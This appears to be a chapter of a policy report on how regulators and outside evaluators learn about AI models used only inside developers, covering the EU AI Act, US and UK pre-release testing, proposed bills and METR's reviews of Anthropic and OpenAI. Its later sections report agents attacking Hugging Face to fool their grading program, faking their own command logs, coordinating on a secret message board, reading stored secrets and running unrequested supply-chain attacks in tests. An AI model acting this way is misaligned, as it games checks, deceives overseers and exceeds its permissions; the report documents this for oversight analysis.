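Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, treats AI models and AI systems differently. Heron's weights are a model, while Heron connected to the company's code, with accounts for staff and permission to launch experiments, is a system. A company comes under the Act if it places a system on the market or "puts it into service", but for a general-purpose model the article mentions only placing on the market.

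The fullest case for covering internal use comes from Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary from Apollo Research that he revised in May 2026. Suppose that staff in the developer's Dublin office use Heron. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Heron with its tools is an AI system. The definition in Article 3(1) turns on what the system does with its inputs, and it makes no difference whether the users are customers or employees.
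2. Giving Heron to the Dublin staff puts that system into service. Article 3(11) defines the term to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". If the company intends Heron to speed up its research, that is the intended purpose.
3. The model inside the system now counts as being on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, this happens when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service.
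4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to Heron, including those for systemic risk.

The argument depends mainly on Recital 97, which lets internal use of a system trigger the duties for the model inside it. It would cover nearly all useful internal deployment because, as Pistillo points out, a model can do little for a company until staff connect it to computers, code and information, which makes it part of a system. On this reading, the Act could reach Heron when the first few researchers in Dublin start working with it. The company couldn't delay compliance until use became "extensive", as it could with SB 53's safety reviews.

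The argument's weak point is its reliance on a recital. European courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. A company would say that Article 2(1)(a) is already clear and needs no interpretation.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that a developer places a model on the market when it gives the model to its own staff. The Act's definition covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation extends the term to goods that a trader uses in its own business. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting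 it into service.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) also warned companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house. She took up the question because OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

### What the Commission has said

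The closest thing to an official answer is in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, one of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market is using it for internal processes that the company needs to supply outsiders with a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites the same example but quotes only the words "internal processes", which makes it look broader than it is.

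The conditions come from Recital 97, whose text Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The recital exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that meet neither condition. This exemption would be pointless if the Act never covered internal use, so it supports Pistillo's reading of the Act as a whole.

Heron may not qualify for the exemption if its agents write much of the code behind the products the company sells, because it is hard to call such agents inessential. Anthropic would struggle to claim that its Claude models are inessential, since they write over 80% of its merged code. A company that used its internal model only to run experiments would have a better argument, at least until the results went into a product.

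The next sentence of Recital 97 may settle the matter for frontier models, because it provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", given the harm they could do. This most naturally means that the exemption for internal processes is meant for weaker models. A company could reply that "always" applies only to models already within the Act's scope, in which case the dispute would again depend on Article 2(1)(a).

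### The argument that it does not

A company that wanted to keep Heron outside the Act would start with the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which gives two triggers for AI systems, "placing on the market" and "putting into service", but only the first for general-purpose models. Lawmakers presumably intended the difference, since they could have repeated "putting into service" if they had wanted internal use to trigger the duties for models.

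The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this exclusion makes it almost impossible to regulate models like those that escaped in the summer of 2026, which were still in internal testing. It says lawmakers had finished products in mind.

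The exclusion plainly covers research on Heron, such as tuning and testing it. But the words "used for research" could also describe research that Heron does on its successor, which is the internal use that worries people most. Recital 97 is narrower, covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Heron would lose that protection once it also repaired the scheduling program or reviewed contracts, though a model used strictly for AI research might keep it.

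Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. A developer could also argue that all its internal use of Heron was testing before release. But if giving Heron to staff counts as putting it into service, the exclusion ends that day, so Article 2(8) can't settle whether the Act covers internal use. The exclusion does apply to the week in which a dozen staff gave Heron coding problems and threw the answers away.

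The other exemption, in Article 2(6), is for systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats this as the main exception for internal use but describes it as narrow, because the company must have both built and used the model for science alone. A general-purpose model doesn't qualify just because the company uses it in its laboratory.

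The Act doesn't define scientific research, though Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research normally uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, takes place in controlled conditions, and isn't aimed at developing a product. By analogy, the exemption would cover "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, and a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. It wouldn't cover a model that finds ways to train the company's next product on fewer chips.

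Pistillo admits that the analogy has problems. Scale is a poor guide to what counts as science, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly science. Purpose is also hard to determine. An internal model might produce a new machine-learning method worth publishing, and the company might build its next product on that method a year later.

The argument that the Act covers frontier models used daily by staff in Europe seems stronger than the argument against, mostly because the exemption in Recital 97 would otherwise make little sense. But it isn't strong enough for officials to rely on, and Pistillo still called the question open in May 2026. The Commission could reduce the doubt by stating in its guidelines that use by a developer's own staff in the EU is covered, and lawmakers could remove it by adding three words to Article 2(1)(a). Huxiu notes that Illinois's new AI safety law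 already lists development among its triggers, although its main disclosure duties begin only at deployment.

### A model that never leaves the United States

Most of the argument above no longer applies if the company instead trains Heron in California, gives it only to staff there and never offers it in Europe. "Own use" has to be "in the Union", the relevant market is the Union's, and Article 2(1)(b) applies to users of AI systems who are established or located in the Union.

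Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to providers and users outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo describes a foreign company that runs an internal research system abroad and sends the results to staff in the EU, who use them. The Act could then cover the system.

Even so, this may achieve less than it seems to, because the article mentions only systems, and the Act regulates systems mainly by what people use them for, such as credit scoring, education or critical infrastructure. A research agent inside an AI company would trigger few of those rules. The duties on systemic risk belong to the model, and Recital 97 extends them only when the company makes the system available on the Union market or puts it into service in the Union. Officials could therefore have authority over Heron as a system but no right to its safety tests.

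| Where Heron works | Clause that could apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Dublin use it | "Own use in the Union", with Recital 97 | The Act probably covers the system and the model |
| Staff in California use it and send results to Dublin | Output "used in the Union" | The Act may cover the system, but probably not the model |
| Staff in California use it, and nothing it makes reaches Europe | None | Outside the Act |
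| Staff in California use it to build Wren, which the company sells in Europe | The duties for Wren | Heron is probably outside, but officials may hear of it through Wren |

In the last case, a court would probably not accept the argument that Heron's output is in use in Europe because Heron prepared Wren's training data. Under that reading, the Act would cover every AI system that had ever helped to make an imported product.

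A company could also easily avoid the Act by switching off its Heron accounts in Dublin and carrying on as before in California. Heron would be just as dangerous there, and its worst failures could spread over the internet, so a rule based on where staff are located is a poor fit.

### What the Code of Practice would give officials

If the Act does apply, most large developers will try to comply through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the Code is voluntary, the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance, and Anthropic has signed it. The documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

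A signatory has to write a Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how it assesses and limits systemic risk. Kwon and Casper expect this to be the main document officials would have for an internal-only model. It would describe the company's policy but contain little about Heron.

The useful document is the Model Report, which contains test results, a description of what the model can do and the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The company must also describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how the safeguards differ between the versions it sells and those it uses itself. Officials could therefore learn from it that forty researchers had a version of Heron without refusal training. But Kwon and Casper point out that the Code ties the report to placing the model on the market.

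This is in tension with their view that most working internal models fall under the Act through Recital 97. If Heron counts as being on the market once the Dublin staff are using it, its Model Report should be due then, and officials would get the report months before any customer got the model. If companies take "market" to mean release, which seems likely while nobody contradicts them, they will submit the report when they release the model, or not at all if they never release it.

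The Code requires companies to assess risk along the "entire model lifecycle", which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). If a company later sells a model, its duties therefore also cover the earlier months of internal use. Pistillo warns that this does not settle which models the Act covers, because it describes what a company must do for a model that is already covered. The lifecycle requirement does not extend these duties to a model that never reaches the market.

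Serious-incident reporting is the most promising part of the Code for internal models. Kwon and Casper read the Code as requiring reports throughout a model's lifecycle, even if the company never releases it, for events such as serious cybersecurity breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure. That requirement is broader than SB 53's, under which the Hugging Face attack didn't count as a reportable incident. But the Code applies only to models within the Act's scope, so whether it covers an internal-only model again depends on Article 2.

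The company decides when a change to a model is "material". It must update the Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety argument no longer holds. The Code lists access to more tools and more computing power per answer as examples of changes that could count. The company also sets its own risk tiers and its own standard for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper worry that developers will describe their offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer precautions. The Commission could disagree with the company's judgment, but only after finding out about the change.

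Heron might still be mentioned in the paperwork for another model. In its report on Wren, the company would have to outline how it plans to develop Wren over the next six months, including by using other AI models. If Heron is doing that work in California, this may be the only routine European document that mentions it.

Article 52 of the Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission about a model within two weeks of it reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. No American state requires this. But Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, so a company that plans never to do either in Europe could claim that it has no duty to notify the Commission.

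| Question | If the Act covers the internal model | If it does not | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems exist? | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold | No notice | The AI Office, by asking |
| What can they do? | A Model Report, though companies may withhold it until release | Nothing before release | The AI Office, which can test the model |
| How do staff use them? | A description in the Model Report | Perhaps a mention in a later model's report | The AI Office, by asking |
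| Does the company follow its safeguards? | The framework, and the safety argument in the report | The framework written for models on sale | The AI Office, if it investigates |
| What has gone wrong? | Reports of serious incidents at any stage | No duty unless a model within the Act took part | The AI Office |

In the second column, the EU rules would do better than SB 53 on every question because officials could demand the evidence behind a claim, but in the third column they would do worse on most questions.

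### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, whereas SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation.

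Stan adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This fits the Commission's view of the lifecycle when a company intends to sell the model in Europe. A company that will only use the model itself could refuse the evaluation by arguing that the Act doesn't apply, and the threat to restrict market access would mean little for a model that isn't on the market. The threat might still matter to a company that sells other models in Europe and wants good relations with its regulator.

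The Commission used its powers within the month. On 29 August its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Huxiu reports that more than thirty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received one, and that the Commission did not publish the full list. The requests reportedly focused on systemic risk and followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

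Those incidents happened during internal testing, so officials who asked about them probably had to ask about internal models too. This is an inference, because the public accounts describe the subject of the requests but not the questions. None of these accounts shows that the Commission asked for a list of internal models or for details of how staff use them in ordinary work.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), published in Lawfare, reports that OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It concludes that the Act made this attack reportable but may not cover future incidents. The difference could depend on which models are involved. OpenAI's test used released models alongside the unreleased one, so at least part of the attack involved products that the Act clearly covers. That would not be true of an attack by an internal model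 alone.

The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores a request or gives incorrect or misleading information, so the requests carry more weight than the letters that American attorneys general sent to OpenAI. They may also force companies and the Commission to address whether the Act covers internal models. A company that receives one must either describe its internal models or tell the AI Office that they fall outside the Act. If it says they fall outside, the Commission will have to accept or contest that answer.

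## Government testing before release and briefings to officials

American and British government testers examine some models before release because the developers let them. Unlike the European Commission, these testers cannot fine an AI company that ignores their questions. Officials also hear about internal models through meetings, notices and private drafts, but they depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

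### What CAISI receives

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models before release. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

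CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware describes these five companies as all the major American labs, a count that excludes Meta.

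Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. A safeguard that refuses a question about breaking into a network would otherwise hide whether the model could answer it. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

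By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, so a few officials knew about systems that the public didn't. NIST's announcement gave the total but not the names of the models, the results or the number of evaluations done before release.

No law requires any of this. In May CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing, and none of the draft bills that would have granted it had passed. A developer could stop sending models, and an administration could probably close the centre without asking Congress. Politics has already disrupted the centre's leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job four days after starting, and White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic.

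### A window of up to thirty days

President Trump created a second voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to design the arrangement. A developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

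The 30 days count back from a release, so officials miss early internal use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If the framework had existed then and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, officials would have got the model 12 days after staff did. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release, so officials would have waited about five months. A model meant only for staff has no release date to count back from. Its developer could still ask the NSA about it, but would have little reason to.

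The designation also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework, even though AI research is the internal use that worries people most.

The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, but an official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). It was still secret on 10 September. Nobody has to publish the test results or say which companies took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public learned that OpenAI had taken part because its chief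 executive, Sam Altman, said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

### Britain's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also depends on developers' consent, since no British statute entitles it to demand access to a model. In 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The two institutes published their report about four weeks after the release.

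In 2026 the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests switched off. The tests included simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other organisations rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks, unasked, against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

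These figures are better evidence about internal use than an ordinary test score is, because the copy the institute tested was closer to what OpenAI's staff can run than to what customers get. OpenAI had removed the guardrails from Sol for the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An official who saw such rates would have good reason to ask what stops the same models from attacking real targets during internal work. The rates apply only to the institute's simulation, though, and don't measure how often OpenAI's agents misbehave in practice. The institute published them on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra.

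### What a test can answer

Suppose CAISI receives Heron in month five, a month before release. CAISI's testers could measure Heron's hacking skills better than almost anyone outside the company. But they wouldn't learn from the tests that forty researchers had used Heron since the first month, or that Heron was preparing the training data for its successor, Wren.

| Question | What testing provides | Who gets it, and when | Who checks it |
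|---|---|---|---|
| Which internal systems exist? | Only the models a developer submits | Testers, usually near release | Nobody checks for missing models |
| What can they do? | Direct measurements, mostly of hacking and weapons skills | Testers before release; sometimes the public afterwards | The testers |
| How do staff use them? | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | Testers, if anyone | Nobody |
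| Does the company follow its safeguards? | Whether filters work on the tested copy | Testers | The testers, but not for staff procedures |
| What has gone wrong? | Misbehaviour during the test | Testers; sometimes the public afterwards | The testers, but not for earlier incidents |

A developer could let officials start testing much earlier. OpenAI says it required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before opening it to wider internal use, and Anthropic ran a similar 24-hour test for Mythos Preview. A company that already pauses for such a test could give CAISI a copy of the model on the same day. Officials would then know about the model when most staff got it, and they could ask how the company planned to use it. They would still learn about it only after the first small group of users had started using it, and they would have to trust the company to tell them about the test.

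### Should access stay voluntary?

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. The White House framework took about two months from order to final text, while Congress had been considering mandatory federal testing since September 2025. CAISI could also renegotiate its agreements as models changed, without waiting for a new law.

Developers may share more with officials who aren't building a case against them. California said its subpoenas to OpenAI produced little new information, while CAISI often gets a working model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic renegotiated its CAISI agreement while it was fighting the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its guardrails on autonomous weapons. But California was seeking evidence of possible lawbreaking, and a company's willingness to let CAISI test what a product can do doesn't show that it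 would volunteer such evidence.

The best argument for government testing, voluntary or not, is that governments have classified expertise. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon would work, a tester needs knowledge that the developer's staff usually can't have. The NSA can compare a model's hacking methods with secret ones. An independent evaluator could do neither without government help.

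Most arguments against a voluntary system concern control. The developer picks the model and the date, and can withdraw, so the least careful company can refuse the test most easily. A Federation of American Scientists proposal on the order, published in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), objects that the government both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside validation. It also criticises the lack of published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. That access is commercially valuable, so secret selection could reward political friends.

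The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it looks. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration is regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". The group advocates binding rules, and it doesn't list the blocked releases. If the claim is right, companies already face something like licensing, but without published standards or a clear way to appeal. Staff can also keep using a blocked model internally unless officials restrict that too.

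In May, ARI asked the administration to make CAISI's reviews mandatory and bar companies that failed from government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. That would give developers a financial reason to take part even if they cared little about their reputations, but the reviews would still take place before public release, not before internal use.

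### When officials hear it from the company

A briefing can cover any of the five questions, including those that tests miss. Its value depends on whether officials can compare what the company tells them with other information.

On 29 September 2026, Trump, Elon Musk and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, and Trump published the text. The signatories promised four layers of control and audit, including strong internal controls over their models' capabilities and alignment, according to ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*. The Associated Press reported that the plan also involves an external auditor and a board committee.

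The companies and the White House decided what went into the Accord. It contains only promises about future conduct, so it gave officials no facts to check. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they have no legal force. The Accord's value to outsiders depends largely on whom the auditors report to. If they report only to company boards, officials will know no more about internal models than before.

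Officials can check more when an agent has interacted with their own systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the government had "immediately" told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems.

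The State Department could compare Anthropic's account with the 20 applications in its own records, but it would need Anthropic's logs to find out what task the agents were doing and which other sites they had tried. Australian officials can likewise check their server logs for what OpenAI's models reached, but OpenAI would have to explain why the models went there. A public hearing would help because legislators could ask questions the company hadn't chosen and reporters could follow up on the answers.

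Anthropic's contacts with Congress have been less open. The company says it has been promoting its policy framework to federal and state lawmakers since June. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, it also wrote a bill that it did not initially publish, and the public learned the details from Politico in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or continued operation only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

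These thresholds are close to those in California's SB 53, which the Hugging Face attack didn't meet. Anthropic called its proposals sensible. Lawmakers can judge the bill's wording for themselves, but they can't easily test claims a company makes about internal models while arguing for it.

Private briefings let a company tell officials about a weakness that it couldn't safely publish, and Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with industry. But if the company gives the warning only in conversation, nobody can later establish whether it mentioned a particular model or incident. Requiring a dated written copy would add little work for the company, and an investigator could compare it with the company's logs.

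### What Congress and the advocates have proposed

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems, including for scheming and loss of human control. According to Kwon and Casper, a company that built a large model only to automate its own research would arguably have to take part, because the duty covers systems developed for use in interstate or foreign commerce. But the bill's ban would not apply to a company that refused to take part and kept the model in its own custody.

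Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would establish CAISI in law with $100 million a year and adopt transparency rules similar to those of California and New York, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A permanent CAISI would be harder for an administration to close, but it wouldn't necessarily learn more about internal use, because the state rules the bill would follow require little detail and leave that detail unchecked.

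The incident-reporting bill that Congress was debating in autumn 2026 would do the most to show what has gone wrong. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA, because developers would have to report attempts to evade oversight before they caused harm. It would probably cover agents that interfered with monitoring of their work, even if they affected nothing outside the company. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 September that senators were also preparing a disclosure measure, which may be a separate proposal, that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

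ARI's August blueprint goes furthest on how staff use internal models. It treats internal use as deployment, so the same federal safety standards would apply whether or not a company sold the model. It covers companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike under SB 53, coverage doesn't depend on revenue, so a well-funded company with nothing on sale could be covered.

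These companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their AI research. The reports would rely on auditable figures, such as the share of computing power that agents use for autonomous work and the share of the agents' output that humans review. Companies could add their own estimates of how many researchers it would take to do the AI's work, but only as a supplement. That limit seems wise, given how little weight METR put on Anthropic's informal staff polls.

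ARI would also require a company to report a material change within four business days of discovering it. Suppose Heron's agents go from using 20% of the company's research computing to 45% mid-quarter. If the company discovers the jump on a Monday, officials would normally hear by Friday. Under SB 53, they might wait three months for a summary, and it might not mention the jump. The company would still be the first to judge whether a change was material, but federal examiners could inspect its records, and it would face penalties for knowingly making false statements.

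Under ARI's proposal, no company would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. This would ease the worry that candid reports could become evidence in lawsuits, though it might not stop a state from using the underlying misconduct against the company. The public would see only summaries of safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual report combining the companies' figures. ARI also wants a standing federal team to examine each developer, much as the Federal Reserve supervises large banks. It concedes that the government probably couldn't continuously examine every company and risk, so it would let accredited private examiners share the work once there are enough of them.

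*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026) describes an ARI framework that would let the federal government see more of how AI is used to build new models. ARI was also trying to influence Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to recommend how to oversee the technology. MeriTalk reported that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting.

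By December 2026 none of these proposals appears to have become law, and ARI's framework was still an advocacy group's plan. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 1 February.

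## Independent evaluators inside the laboratories

A few private researchers see more of the companies' internal work than most officials do. METR has measured Anthropic's research speed-up, reviewed the company's risk reports and investigated the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's premises. Since October 2026, it has also had a team working inside Anthropic. The companies agreed to this work voluntarily, so what the public learns depends largely on the terms the companies accepted.

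### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered the danger that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development, which might speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, arguing that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher and that AI research was a good early proxy for what models could do in other fields.

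Anthropic could no longer use ordinary tests to show that Opus 4.6 fell below its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, because its models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of independent work. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

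In May, METR published its assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had given METR's staff the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR also had material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

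METR's main objection was that the least worrying answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Suppose the developer of Heron, our imaginary model, asked 16 researchers the same question, and they all thought there was a 40% chance. They would all tick "unlikely", and the result would look the same as if they had all thought the chance was 1%. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, given what it had found in its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

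METR had smaller complaints about the survey. Its title and opening line stated that Anthropic would use staff's answers to decide whether the model required ASL-4, a stricter tier of the company's safety rules. One heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", which could nudge people towards low answers. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

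Anthropic and METR disagreed more deeply about what would count as dangerous. Anthropic tried to rule out full automation of research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if people chose the direction while models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. In later work at Anthropic, METR attributed most of the recent speed-up to AI that assists researchers, which made its objection look stronger.

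METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. An internal model has no record of public use, so a reviewer of Heron would have only the developer's evidence and whatever tests the developer allowed.

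METR asked Anthropic to do the following in future surveys:

- offer an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage;
- question more people, and state what access they had to the model and for how long;
- use neutral wording.

It also recommended reporting metrics that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power.

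### Why there are two versions

On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review. The original covered the report as it then stood. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections and dropped the objections those corrections would resolve.

The more important correction concerned the survey. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five people it followed up with never directly answered the question. So 15 people had said the model was unlikely to meet the threshold, and Anthropic had counted the one missing answer as a no. The other correction added the word "modest" to Anthropic's description of the improvements to the model's tools, as in the survey.

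METR recommends that readers use the original, and it promised another update if Anthropic's changes differed materially from what it expected. METR (2026) had also issued two versions of its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Publishing both is good practice, since a single corrected version would have hidden the miscounted answer.

A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to remove sensitive information from either of METR's reviews and to veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR was also free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. METR said it wanted future companies to have the right to redact but not to veto.

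### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour in the July attack. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises at the end of July. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

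They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' secret message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given hacking tasks that couldn't be completed as intended because of mistakes in the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that marked their work operated, so that they could fool it.

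Some agents also learned to fake their own records, running one command while the transcript showed another. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the fakes they saw were small trials, but anyone overseeing internal models through their logs would need records that the agents can't alter.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about what the agents did, and why, between 26 June and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigation did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

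Much of what happened in those later days is known only from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took over computers OpenAI was using to run tests, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. No outsider has investigated that episode. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

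Two limits also weaken the findings. The investigators couldn't question the internal model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The three of them also had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity in the incident. METR admitted it couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them.

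OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The private version quoted the models' unedited reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in public, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. METR could describe the terms of the work and state whether any important information was missing. It said none was, except where the text noted it.

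The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they acknowledged that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the investigators published a good deal that embarrassed OpenAI and were open about what they couldn't examine. A commenter on LessWrong's copy therefore went too far in writing that no other industry would call such a report independent. But OpenAI kept for itself the question of why its monitoring hadn't caught the agents, where it was most exposed.

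According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asked companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

### Moving evaluators in

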